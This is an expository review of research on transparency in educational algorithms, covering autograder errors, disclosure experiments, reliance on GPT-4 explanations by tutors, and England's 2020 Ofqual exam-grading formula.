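When an autograder accepts a wrong answer, the student loses no marks but may be left believing something false. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the same course in autumn 2021. The study analysed results from 36 students who took an online survey and 29 who were interviewed. Each student answered practice questions with feedback, then answered slightly changed versions without it, such as one with "greater than" in place of "less than".

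To produce enough marking errors to study, the researchers marked two of the practice questions right and two wrong, whatever the student wrote, and told the students about this afterwards. They then estimated how each combination of answer and mark affected the student's chance of getting the second version right.

| Practice answer | Mark received | Second version right (interviews) | Second version right (survey) |
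|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40% | 37% |
| Wrong | Right (error) | 29% | 16% |
| Correct | Right | 67% | 67% |
| Correct | Wrong (error) | 62% | 36% |

Accepting a wrong answer harmed learning in both groups. Rejecting a correct one had a clear effect only in the survey group. The interviewees had to explain their thinking after each question, and Li and colleagues suspect that this protected them.

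The screen always showed sample correct answers that students could use to catch an error, but many didn't look at them. In the survey, students spent an average of about five seconds on the feedback when the software correctly rejected a wrong answer, and about a second and a half less when it wrongly accepted one. They recognised that their answer was wrong about 75% of the time after a rejection but only 20% of the time after an acceptance. Some interviewees read the samples carefully and still decided that their wrong answer was close enough. The software's mark seems to have influenced how they read the samples.

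In the survey, students expecting an A noticed a wrongly accepted answer 18% of the time, compared with 28% for other students, perhaps because they were more confident. Their estimated chance of getting the second version right fell by 26 percentage points, twice the fall for students with lower grades, though it was higher to begin with.

The researchers could control the marks but not who wrote a wrong answer, so the estimates depend on statistical adjustments for differences between students and questions. Both versions of a question also appeared in the same session, so the results don't show how long the harm lasts.

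The results complicate the instructor's earlier decision to set the 2020 autograder to accept more wrong answers so that it would reject fewer correct ones, since wrongful rejections seemed more harmful. That is reasonable in an exam, where a wrongful rejection loses the student marks, but in homework, where students had unlimited attempts, a wrongful acceptance may do more harm because it gives them no reason to try again. A teacher who knew that the threshold was adjustable could ask for different settings for homework and exams.

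### Feedback with criteria and a next step

One remedy is to explain the verdict and suggest what to do. Instead of "Engagement: low", a dashboard could show a student that they have opened two of the five units for the next assignment, that unit four covers the method the assignment requires, and that they can ignore the message if they have read the units on paper. The student can then see what the software counted, recognise whether it missed something, and act without having to interpret a colour.

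The distance learners' enthusiasm for the study recommender supports this approach, but it only shows what students like. The recommender also needs to be explained, because it ranks material partly by what earlier students with marks above 75% had used. Strong students may read optional chapters because they are already ahead, so a weaker student who copied them might spend an evening on an extra chapter instead of the basics.

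The order of the feedback may matter as much as its content. The Illinois students had sample answers, but they saw the mark at the same time and often stopped at the mark. Software could show the sample first, ask students to find any differences from their own answer, and then reveal the mark. Li and colleagues didn't test this order, but the interviewees were harmed less, which suggests that making students think about feedback is worth trying.

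### Learner models that students can correct

Tutoring software usually hides its learner model, its estimate of what a student knows, from the student. An open learner model is one the student can see, and some versions also let the student challenge or change it. A tutor with the three-in-a-row rule and an open learner model would display "fractions: mastered" with the three correct answers beneath it. A student who had guessed one of them could say so and ask for another question.

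An open learner model shows one student what the system has concluded about them, which is more specific than most of what the Transparency Index requires. A datasheet, for example, describes the students whose data trained the system. Open learner models are still uncommon. *Human-Centred Development of Indicators for Self-Service Learning Analytics* (Joarder and Chatti, 2026) cites a review in which 37 of 49 learning-analytics papers raised transparency as a significant concern, and lists open learner models among the few technical solutions researchers had offered.

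Students can correct only the errors they notice and want to correct. The Illinois results suggest that they would often challenge an estimate that was too low and leave one that was too high. Over time, their corrections could make the model's estimates too high. Software can reduce this risk by responding to an objection with another question and using the student's answer to settle the disagreement. It should also sometimes test skills it lists as mastered, since few students will volunteer that they have forgotten one.

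Some distance learners wanted similar control over the dashboard, such as a place to enter their own goals or record offline study. Goals would be easy to add, because the software only has to display progress towards them. Offline hours are harder, because a model trained on clicks can't use them to predict a grade until developers have collected the same data from earlier students whose results they know. Until then, the dashboard could show these hours beside the prediction as a warning that clicks don't capture all of a student's study.

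### Building the indicator yourself

Joarder and Chatti distinguish transparency through explanation, where the system gives reasons for a result, from transparency through exploration, where users change the settings and see how the result changes. Their Indicator Editor lets people build their own indicators without programming. A user chooses the data, filters them by activity, date or person, selects an analysis and picks a chart. They can then put the result on their dashboard and go back to change any step.

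In one of the paper's scenarios, a professor wants to know how much students use the course materials and builds two indicators. One counts how many times the materials are opened, and the other counts how many different students open them. A total of 300 opens could mean that 300 students opened the materials once or that ten students opened them 30 times each. A ready-made dashboard could label either indicator "engagement". Anyone who has had to choose between the two knows what the number measures and what it leaves out.

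To evaluate the tool, Joarder and Chatti asked 15 students and teachers to think aloud while using it, then interviewed them. They report that control over the process improved users' sense of transparency, trust and satisfaction. These are perceptions, and the paper distinguishes what a system reveals from what users feel they understand. A person could enjoy building a chart and still misread it. The study also wasn't designed to show whether the indicators improved learning.

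The editor creates only indicators that use simple statistics, not machine-learning predictions, so it makes transparent only the part of learning analytics that was already easiest to explain. It can show a student how a click count became "engagement", but not why a model raised a red flag based on that figure. Wider access to data may also conflict with privacy. In another of the scenarios, a student finds out which parts of the lecture videos her classmates watch most. The Open University, by contrast, let its interviewees see only their own data on the screen, to protect everyone else's privacy.

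### Who does the extra work

All three remedies give learners extra work on top of their coursework, whether reading reasons, checking a model of their own knowledge or designing a chart. Tsai and colleagues make this objection to transparency in general, because it puts the burden on individuals to find information and assumes they can make good decisions with it.

The evidence supports the objection. The students in Li and colleagues' survey often spent only a few seconds on feedback, even with sample answers in front of them. One interviewee, who got every question wrong, couldn't judge whether the autograder was right and agreed with it by default. She said she would rather talk the material through with a tutor. The Indicator Editor is meant for people who already know some data analysis. All ten people who tried the early prototypes were familiar with such tools, yet three of the first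 five found the number of options overwhelming, and three of the next five had trouble matching the data to the analysis. Most school pupils would need a lot of help to use it.

Still, these remedies differ in how much effort they require. A message with a clear reason and a next step may save time, because the student no longer has to work out what "amber" means. Students can ignore an open learner model until something looks wrong. The Indicator Editor takes the most effort to use, so it suits a teacher or a data-minded student who can build an indicator once and share it with a class. Fair treatment should not depend on using any of these tools, and a student's learner model should be accurate even if the student never opens it.

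Teachers can do some of the interpretation. Several distance learners wanted to go through the dashboard with their tutor. Rets and colleagues cite earlier research at their university in which students whose teachers used the dashboard did better than the same teachers' students the year before, when the teachers hadn't used it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that learners can benefit from analytics without reading the charts themselves. However, this moves the work to tutors, and staff in Tsai and colleagues' focus groups doubted they could provide such personal support with their existing workloads.

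Institutions can also do the checking that students do badly. The Illinois staff re-marked rejected exam answers, so no student needed to spot a wrongful rejection or know how to appeal. Staff also checked the answers that the autograder had accepted, but only to measure its error rate, and they took away no marks, which was fair to the students. Staff could also have told each student which accepted answers were wrong, while still letting them keep the marks.

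## What happens when students are told how a system works

The Illinois staff might have reassured their students with one sentence about regrading exam answers. Researchers can test this kind of idea by giving only some people information about a system and comparing them with the rest. Most have compared how much the two groups trust the system, usually by asking how fair or accurate it seems. Few have tested whether the information helps people notice when the system is wrong.

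### When the grade is lower than expected

Students in a large university class were upset to learn that some teaching assistants graded homework more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised to correct for this statistically, but were upset again when they saw their original and adjusted grades. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an experiment based on this episode.

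The participants were taking an online course in which they graded one another's essays. Software combined each essay's grades and adjusted them for how harsh and how reliable each grader was. Of the 120 learners who took part, 103 had graded their own essay and submitted it in time. Kizilcec randomly assigned them to three versions of the page that showed their grade:

- 39 learners saw one sentence, which gave the grade and described it as the one they had received from their peers.
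- 34 learners also read that software had adjusted the grade for bias and accuracy, using "a statistical procedure that employs an expectation maximization algorithm".
- 30 learners read the same explanation and saw each peer's raw grade and the adjustments.

On the same page, learners rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6. A grade counted as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the grade the learner had given their own essay.

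| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When learners saw only a grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others did. Explaining the procedure removed this difference, but also showing the raw grades brought it back. Across all 103 learners, the amount of information did not affect average trust.

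The cells of this table average only about 17 people each. Kizilcec tested the gap between the two columns in each row, so the evidence that raw grades eroded trust is that the gap reappeared when students saw them. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of 3.72 with 2.77 would be.

Kizilcec offers two explanations for the effect of the raw grades. They may have confused people, since learners who saw them reported understanding the system less well than those who saw only the procedure. Or they may have drawn attention away from the fair procedure and back to the disappointing result. A third possibility is that the raw grades gave people a good reason for doubt. In earlier research that Kizilcec cites, only 66% of median peer grades came within 10% of the instructor's grade. A learner who sees that three peers gave the same essay very different grades has seen real evidence that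 peer grading is imprecise.

It also seems unlikely that understanding expectation maximisation reassured many learners. They had read that the software corrected for harsh graders, which sounds fair whether or not it works well. Kizilcec suggests that presenting the adjustment as a fair way to reduce bias may have been necessary for the effect.

Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, tested two disclosures about an automated essay scorer: a written explanation of how the system worked in general and a statement of its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation, which fits Kizilcec's finding of no average effect. The grade did matter, especially how far it was from the grade students had estimated for themselves. This suggests that researchers who ignore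 the grade may miss most of what drives students' opinions.

### Telling students about a GPT-4 autograder

Orgill and colleagues ran their trial in an introductory computing course at a large public university in the United States. In the second-to-last week of the semester, students could earn a little extra credit by explaining pieces of code in plain English. GPT-4 graded their answers and gave written feedback. The students already knew this kind of question, but the course's usual autograder only marked answers right or wrong.

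The researchers randomly assigned 74 students to a control group, which learned only that an AI autograder would do the grading. The 81 students in the other group read a statement with several pieces of information:

- The developers had used earlier students' answers, which experienced staff and researchers had checked.
- The autograder was about as accurate as human graders.
- It judged the overall meaning of an answer and did not look for keywords.
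- It was occasionally wrong, so students could reword an answer that it rejected. If it rejected the new version too, they should consider bigger changes.

These students then took a short quiz on the statement, which they could attempt several times. Next to each coding question, they also saw how many real answers the researchers had tested the autograder on and how accurate it had been.

In a survey afterwards, students rated their agreement with statements from −2 to 2.

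| Statement | Told | Not told | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.027 |
| The feedback helped me improve my explanations | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.083 |
| I am satisfied with the experience | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| I would like these autograders to help me prepare for exams | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| I would like these autograders to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
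| I would rather wait a week for human feedback | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.98 |

The clearest effect was on perceived accuracy, which differed by about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.027). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the disclosure had no effect. On its own, 0.027 is reasonable evidence, but this was one of nine comparisons. If the disclosure had changed nothing and the nine were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

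Students had also just read that the autograder was about as accurate as a person, and had answered a quiz on it. Some may have repeated this in the survey. The researchers didn't test whether students had become better at telling correct grades from mistaken ones.

The accuracy figures could also look more certain than they were. The researchers aimed for an accuracy above 80% and at least 20 test answers per question. If an autograder marks 16 out of 20 answers correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Students saw the number of test answers, but few beginners would know how uncertain that made the accuracy figure.

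Orgill and colleagues' statement included advice for students whose answers the autograder had rejected, but nothing about wrong answers it might accept. Students who followed the advice would still have no reason to question a wrong answer marked correct, the error that most clearly harmed learning in Li and colleagues' experiment.

Both groups were already fairly willing to have the autograder grade their exams. Orgill and colleagues suggest this may be because course staff already checked automated exam grades and students could appeal. If so, an existing safeguard increased acceptance more than the new information did. Students may also have liked the novelty of getting written feedback. Among those who answered the question, similar shares of the two groups complained that the autograder was too strict (26% in the informed group and 30% in the control group).

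The informed students did write more when the researchers invited further comments, averaging 34 characters against 13. Orgill and colleagues think transparency may make students more willing to give their opinions. That would help a school that relies on students to report problems. However, 34 characters is about six words, and more than half of the informed students who answered had nothing to add.

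### Explaining an estimate of what a student knows

Some tutoring software uses Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, an algorithm that estimates the probability that a student has learned a topic and updates it after every answer. It allows for two kinds of misleading answer. A student who hasn't learned the topic may guess correctly, and one who has may slip and get it wrong. If k is the current probability that the student has learned the topic, then:

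k after a correct answer = k × (1 − slip) / (k × (1 − slip) + (1 − k) × guess)

k after a wrong answer = k × slip / (k × slip + (1 − k) × (1 − guess))

The algorithm then raises the result slightly, because the student may have learned something from the question. Suppose k is 0.5, the chance of a slip is 10%, and the question is true or false, so the chance of a correct guess is 50%. A correct answer raises k to 0.64 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.17. With a 10% chance of learning from the question, these values become 0.68 and 0.25.

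Software might count the topic as learned when k passes 0.95. In this example, that would take five correct true-or-false answers in a row. If students could guess correctly only 10% of the time, two would be enough. The simpler rule from the opening section requires three correct answers in a row for both kinds of question.

In *Effects of Algorithmic Transparency in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing on Trust and Perceived Accuracy*, Williamson and Kizilcec (2021) wondered whether educational platforms avoided this algorithm because it was hard to explain. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 170 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded 34, mostly for failing comprehension questions, which left 136.

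Participants imagined preparing for a university admission test with an app that would stop asking about a topic once it judged that they had learned it. They all first saw and rated the three-in-a-row rule. They then saw one of four presentations of the Bayesian algorithm. Two had a one-sentence description, and two had a longer explanation of guesses, slips and the 95% threshold. Within each pair, one had a plain table of right and wrong answers, and the other had a table coloured to show how the estimate changed.

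People who received both the explanation and the coloured table became more confident in the app (p = 0.038) and thought the algorithm was more accurate (p = 0.023), relative to the simpler rule. Trust also rose, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.076). Participants already preferred the Bayesian algorithm on average, and explaining it did not significantly strengthen this preference.

Participants also found the algorithm more sophisticated after the fuller explanations, but their ratings of how well they understood it relative to the simpler rule did not change significantly. So the explanations may have worked partly by making the algorithm sound impressive. They included some inputs, such as the number of hints and the time a student takes, that extended versions of the algorithm can use but the basic one doesn't. Evidence is also mixed on whether Bayesian Knowledge Tracing models learning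 better than the three-in-a-row rule, so it is unclear whether the participants were right to think it more accurate.

The participants were also paid survey-takers who were not at risk of failing a test. A student who has been stuck on fractions for an hour might react differently to the same explanation.

### Understanding more without trusting more

Self-reported understanding is easy to measure but may be wrong. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) also used a quiz. They built a model that sorted applicants to a master's programme into strong accept, weak accept, weak reject and strong reject. It added up weighted attributes such as test scores, much as Montana's system does. They trained it on 100 invented student profiles that matched the statistics of a real university's applicants.

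Of the 202 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 199 passed an attention check and were kept in the study. The control group saw only a list of the attributes, while four other groups saw different explanations. Two of these groups could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, and the other two could only browse fixed examples. One group in each pair also saw a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed. All participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

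| Explanation | Average quiz score out of 12 |
|---|---:|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 |
| Fixed examples and bar chart | 6.0 |
| Adjustable details | 6.9 |
| Adjustable details and bar chart | 7.5 |

All the gains were statistically significant except the one from fixed examples alone. The best explanation raised the score by almost three points, but people who used it still got more than a third of the questions wrong. It also took about seven minutes longer than the attribute list. The bar chart improved people's scores without making them feel they understood better, perhaps because it showed them how complicated the decision was.

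Trust was about the same in all five groups. Some participants said they disliked having a machine make the final decision, or that software would miss exceptional cases. One wanted an interview so they could make their case to an admissions officer in person. A right of appeal might meet that objection, which a better bar chart can't do.

Others complained about the model itself. The researchers had hidden the names of some attributes so that people couldn't answer the quiz from general knowledge. One participant wrote that these "mystery variables" carried a lot of weight and made full trust impossible. That reaction seems sensible, and it requires some understanding of the model. All the groups saw the unnamed attributes, so the attributes can't explain the differences between groups, but they may have lowered trust across every group.

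*Towards More Transparency in Learning Analytics* (Sepp, 2025) found a similar split between knowing and approving. It tested only disclosure about data, with 187 students at a regional Australian university. Each student read one of three statements about data collection at a fictional university. The first was vague, the second listed what the university collected and why, and the third presented these details with icons, like a nutrition label.

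Students then rated how sure they were that the university collected each of 18 items, from their name to the word count of their forum posts. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average was 3.34 after the vague statement, 4.05 after the detailed text and 3.91 after the label. These ratings partly measure how well students had read the list, since they had just seen it. The difference between the text and the label was not significant overall, but it was large for IP addresses. Confidence that the university collected them was 4.26 after the text and 3.18 after the label, which was slightly lower than after the vague statement.

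The detailed statements did not significantly change students' acceptance of data collection or their views on who should have access. The acceptance result needs some caution because the overall averages Sepp reports are higher than the average for any individual question listed. However, the answers to those questions look similar across the groups. Students' agreement that they trusted the university was 3.50 after the vague statement, 3.29 after the text and 3.37 after the label.

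Students in the study also tended to believe that private companies had no access to their data, but Sepp points out that the suppliers of universities' online platforms do. The statements covered what the university collected but not who could see it, so a student could read them in full and still hold this mistaken belief.

### What the experiments disclosed

The table sorts these disclosures under the three requirements and includes one more trial. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* (2026) reports that explaining SHAP, a method for showing how much each input contributed to a language model's essay score, increased students' trust.

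| Study | What people learned | Requirement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilcec | How software adjusted peer grades; for some, the raw grades too | Algorithmic, plus the learner's own data | The procedure closed the trust gap; raw grades reopened it |
| Conijn and colleagues | How an essay scorer works, or how accurate it is | Algorithmic | No change in trust |
| *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* | How an explanation method works | Algorithmic | Trust rose |
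| Williamson and Kizilcec | How software estimates learning | Algorithmic | Perceived accuracy rose |
| Cheng and colleagues | How a model weighs applicants' attributes | Algorithmic | Understanding rose; trust did not |
| Sepp | What a university collects and why | Data | Awareness rose; acceptance did not |
| Orgill and colleagues | Test data, accuracy, workings and what to do about errors | All three | Perceived accuracy rose |

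Orgill and colleagues' statement combined data transparency (the earlier students' answers), algorithmic transparency (the accuracy figures and how the autograder judged answers) and implementation transparency (what to do after a rejection). The results don't show which part made the autograder seem more accurate. The claim that it matched human graders might have been enough by itself.

The data part of the explanation also lacked detail. The researchers had given GPT-4 some sample answers in its instructions and tested it on others. Students read that the developers had used earlier students' answers, which could suggest that the autograder had learned mainly from people like them. They learned nothing about the text OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

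The raw grades shown to students in Kizilcec's study don't fit neatly under any of the requirements. Data transparency in the index mostly covers the data developers use to build a system, whereas these were the grades behind one learner's result. The finding that showing them eroded trust is therefore not evidence that a datasheet would erode trust.

Researchers could separate the effects of the three kinds of information by giving each student a random combination of them. With the 155 students in Orgill and colleagues' study, each of the eight combinations, including none, would have only about 19 students, but about half of all the students would receive each kind of information. Researchers could therefore estimate the average effect of each kind almost as precisely as Orgill and colleagues estimated the effect of the whole bundle. They would need many more students to find out whether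 one kind of information works better alongside another.

Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022), in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, recommend another control, a placebo explanation that gives no real insight into the system. If students trust a system just as much after a placebo as after a real explanation, their trust probably comes from the wording or the appearance of openness. A placebo would have been useful in Kizilcec's study, where the most effective text contained a technical term that few learners would know.

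None of the trials in the table tested implementation transparency alone. Researchers could do so cheaply by telling only some students that staff will regrade rejected answers.

### Why trust is the wrong target

Honest disclosure should sometimes reduce trust in a system. If a school told students that an essay grader had given the same text scores ranging from 1 to 14, their trust should fall. A researcher who measured only trust would rate a false but reassuring statement above this useful warning.

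Appropriate reliance is a more useful goal than trust. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does. People rely on a system appropriately if they accept its correct output and reject its incorrect output. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

How much students trust AI may not match how much they rely on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a small interview-style study, eight students compared explanations from AI and from human experts. They trusted the experts more but relied more on the AI, because it was always available and they could ask it questions without fear of being judged. If a university made these students more suspicious of AI, they might still rely on it as much.

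A single trust score can also hide opposite errors in trust. Students who used the older Illinois autograder trusted its rejections too little and its acceptances too much. A disclosure that corrected both errors might leave overall trust unchanged, so a survey that measured only overall trust would miss the improvement.

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only if they know when the system is right. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) gave students both accurate and misleading programming advice. The study aimed to identify factors associated with appropriate reliance, so it doesn't show how disclosure would affect it.

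### Reasons made people agree with mistakes

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations this way with 47 trained tutors and 48 other people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Everyone judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning a specific effort instead of just saying "good job". Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the correct answers.

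Participants worked through five sets of 20 cases. In one set they had no help. In the others they saw GPT-4's verdict, either alone or with written reasons, highlighted phrases, or both. The researchers chose the cases so that GPT-4 was right in 16 of each 20 and wrong in four. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who got one of those four wrong had given the same answer as GPT-4. The reported error rates can therefore be turned into rates of agreement:

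| What participants saw | GPT-4 right: tutors agreed | GPT-4 right: others agreed | GPT-4 wrong: tutors agreed | GPT-4 wrong: others agreed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI (same answer by chance or judgement) | 75% | 78% | 52% | 54% |
| Verdict | 79% | 87% | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict and reasons | 84% | 89% | 75% | 80% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 80% | 90% | 65% | 79% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 84% | 92% | 72% | 84% |

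When GPT-4 was wrong, tutors working without help made the same mistake about half the time, presumably because these cases were hard. Seeing GPT-4's verdict raised this to 66%, and adding the written reasons raised it to 75%. The reasons also made tutors more likely to accept correct verdicts. Across all participants, written reasons significantly increased agreement with GPT-4 both when it was right and when it was wrong, while highlighting had no significant effect in either case.

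GPT-4's reasons persuaded tutors without helping them tell good advice from bad. Tutors who saw only its verdict agreed with it 13 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. For tutors who also saw its reasons, the difference was 9 points.

The two effects of the reasons nearly cancelled out. Tutors got 70% of cases right with the verdict alone and 73% with reasons, and Chen and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy. Whether reasons help depends on how accurate the AI is. If tutors' rates of agreement stayed the same, reasons would make them less accurate whenever GPT-4 was right less than about 64% of the time. A school can't tell whether a product is above that threshold without its error rates for the school's own kind of work.

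Tutors also took longer when they had reasons to read, spending about ten seconds on each case compared with six when they saw only the verdict. Neither the tutors nor the other participants matched the 80% that GPT-4 scored alone in these cases. The tutors accepted fewer of GPT-4's mistakes than the others did, but they also overrode more of its correct verdicts, so they did slightly worse overall.

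Tutors who saw GPT-4's verdict and reasons caught only a quarter of its mistakes, while tutors working alone gave the right answer in almost half of the same kind of case. This is a problem for anyone who relies on people to catch an AI's errors. A school could ask teachers to decide on a grade before they see the AI's, although Chen and colleagues did not test this.

The study covers only one short task, and GPT-4 was always right in the first five cases of each set, which may have encouraged people to follow it. GPT-4 also generated the written reasons, so they may not accurately describe how it reached its verdict.

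*Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different kind of system, one that made recommendations from measures calculated from raw data. People trusted and followed the recommendations more when experts had designed the measures than when software had generated them, but they also followed too many wrong recommendations. Developers who choose a model because its inputs make sense to students may therefore need to warn students more clearly about its mistakes.

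### Evidence from teachers and classrooms

Teachers may need different explanations from the ones engineers would write. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance* (2025) compared several types of explanation with 41 practising chemistry teachers, each of whom saw more than one type. The teachers understood explanations based on subject matter better than those based on patterns in data. For example, a teacher can probably do more with "this student confuses mass and volume" than with a list of the answers that most affected a prediction. Teachers who understood a recommendation better also tended to trust and accept it more, but this was only a correlation, and acceptance is only good when the recommendation is right. Teachers' willingness to use the tools also depended on their views about teaching and on whether the tools would save them work.

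Explanations may make teachers more critical of an AI as well as more trusting. *Report from Workshop on Dialogue alongside Artificial Intelligence* (McKenna, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which some teachers received only an AI's scores and others also received explanations. In preliminary results, the second group trusted the AI more but also spent more time discussing and sometimes questioning its reasons. This is weak evidence, because the report gives no figures and its writers used a language model to draft it from participants' notes and slides. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people judged each case in seconds and had nobody to discuss it with.

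A warning may be more useful than a long explanation. *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a classroom experiment with 252 school students. Those who read a warning that the on-screen helper in their maths software might make mistakes sought help more often. Unlike most of the trials, this one measured what students did. But the result doesn't establish that the warned students caught more mistakes, since a student might ask for more help either to check a doubtful answer or because the warning had made them less confident.

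Researchers could use existing methods to test how a warning or an explanation affects students. Li and colleagues planted marking errors in practice questions and recorded whether students noticed them. Another team could do the same but give only half of the students a warning or an explanation, then compare how many errors each group caught, how many correct marks each group wrongly disputed, and how much each group learned.

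## Four scoring and prediction systems in use

Researchers running an experiment know which outputs are wrong, but once a system is in use, somebody has to find the errors. Public records show what the authorities disclosed and who noticed a problem in four cases: exam grades in England, teacher ratings in Houston, dropout warnings in Wisconsin and essay scores in Massachusetts. All four drew attention because people complained or something broke, so they can't show how often such systems fail, but they do show whether an authority can meet one of the three requirements and still fall short on another.

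### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. Schools instead sent the exam boards the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, along with a ranking of the students in that subject. The boards then calculated final grades with a formula from Ofqual, the exam regulator.

*Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* explains why Ofqual didn't simply accept the teachers' grades. For A levels, which English students usually take at 18, accepting them would have raised the share of A* grades (the highest) from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools had also been more generous than others, so students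 with cautious teachers would have lost out.

The formula was a statistical model, not machine learning. Officials wrote the rule themselves, and anyone with the right figures could apply it in a spreadsheet. For each grade, it was:

P = c + r × (q − p)

P is the share of this year's class that should get that grade or a better one. The calculation starts from c, the share of the school's students who did so in recent years. The other terms adjust c for how strong this year's class is. Ofqual used students' earlier exam results (GCSEs, for A-level students) to predict how each class would do if it progressed like similar students nationally. This prediction is p for past classes and q for this year's, so q − p is positive when this year's class looks stronger. The term r is the share of students with earlier results on record, in past classes or this one, whichever is lower. It shrinks the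 adjustment when many records are missing.

Ofqual's report gives the example of a class of 35 students. In earlier years, 42.7% of the school's students had earned a B or better. Based on the national pattern, 38.3% of those students and 43.7% of the 2020 class were expected to do so. Of the 35 students, 31 had earlier results, so r was 0.89. The predicted share for the class is therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%, or 16.6 students, which rounds to 17.

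| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Predicted, past classes (p) | Predicted, 2020 class (q) | Final share (P) | Students out of 35 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A* | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 3 |
| A | 19.1% | 18.8% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 8 |
| B | 42.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 47.5% | 17 |
| C | 74.2% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 79.1% | 28 |
| D | 88.8% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 92.3% | 32 |
| E | 95.5% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 34 |

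(Ofqual's own version of the A row ends at 22.7%, because two of its figures change between one step and the next. The slip doesn't alter anyone's grade.)

The exam boards then assigned the grades by rank. The top three students got an A*, the next five an A, and so on down to the 35th, who got a U, meaning no grade. If the teacher had thought that 20 students deserved a B or better, those ranked 18th to 20th would drop to a C without anyone looking at their work. The 35th would fail even if the teacher had expected a pass. Finally, the boards could move students close to a grade boundary up or down to bring the national results into line with predictions.

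The formula doesn't use the teachers' grades, so for a class of this size, teachers influenced the results only through the ranking. Ofqual saw this as a strength because a school couldn't gain by grading generously.

The boards made an exception for small groups, giving more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, looking across past and current entries. Percentages from a handful of past students are unreliable, and Ofqual said, correctly, that no statistical model could reliably predict grades for particularly small groups. But teachers' grades tended to be generous, so a student in a class of six was more likely to keep a generous grade than an equally good student in a class of 35. Ofqual acknowledged that this made results in some A-level subjects much higher.

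Schools knew the outline of the method before results day. In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results*, Ofqual said it had tested several approaches and chosen the fairest and most accurate. In an explainer for schools, it also said the model would ignore whether a school's results were improving, because very few schools had trends steady enough to project. A school that had recently become much better at teaching chemistry would therefore get grades that reflected its older, weaker results.

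Ofqual published the formula and the worked class example in its full report on 13 August, the day students received their A-level results. FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020* lists the report at 319 pages. Ofqual released computer code for the calculation months later, according to Education Business' *Code used to calculate qualification grades in summer 2020 published*.

About 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teacher's. The summary of Ofqual's report gives the more reassuring figure that 96.4% of grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. Both figures can be true because most of the cuts were by a single grade, but a student can lose a university place because of one grade.

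The accuracy tests used the same one-grade margin. On data from 2019, the model placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That test appears to leave out schools with fewer than ten students in the subject, and it assumed that schools would rank their students correctly. Ofqual anticipated criticism of the model's imprecision, pointing out that ordinary exams are imprecise too and that the model's accuracy was broadly comparable to the consistency of examiners' marking. This is a fair point about averages, but it offers less to a student who wants to challenge a result, because an exam leaves a paper that someone can mark again and the model does not.

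Teachers could see what had happened without reading 319 pages, by comparing the grades they had submitted with the ones that came back. On 17 August, four days after results day, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades as the sole basis for results. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Ofqual later conceded in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* that the process "did not command public confidence". The reversal also brought back the problem Ofqual had set out to prevent, since students with generous teachers now did better than those with strict ones.

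Ofqual disputed the charge that the model disadvantaged poorer students. Its *Annex Q* (2020) found that the adjustments were similar in size across social groups. The gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off students at A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades.

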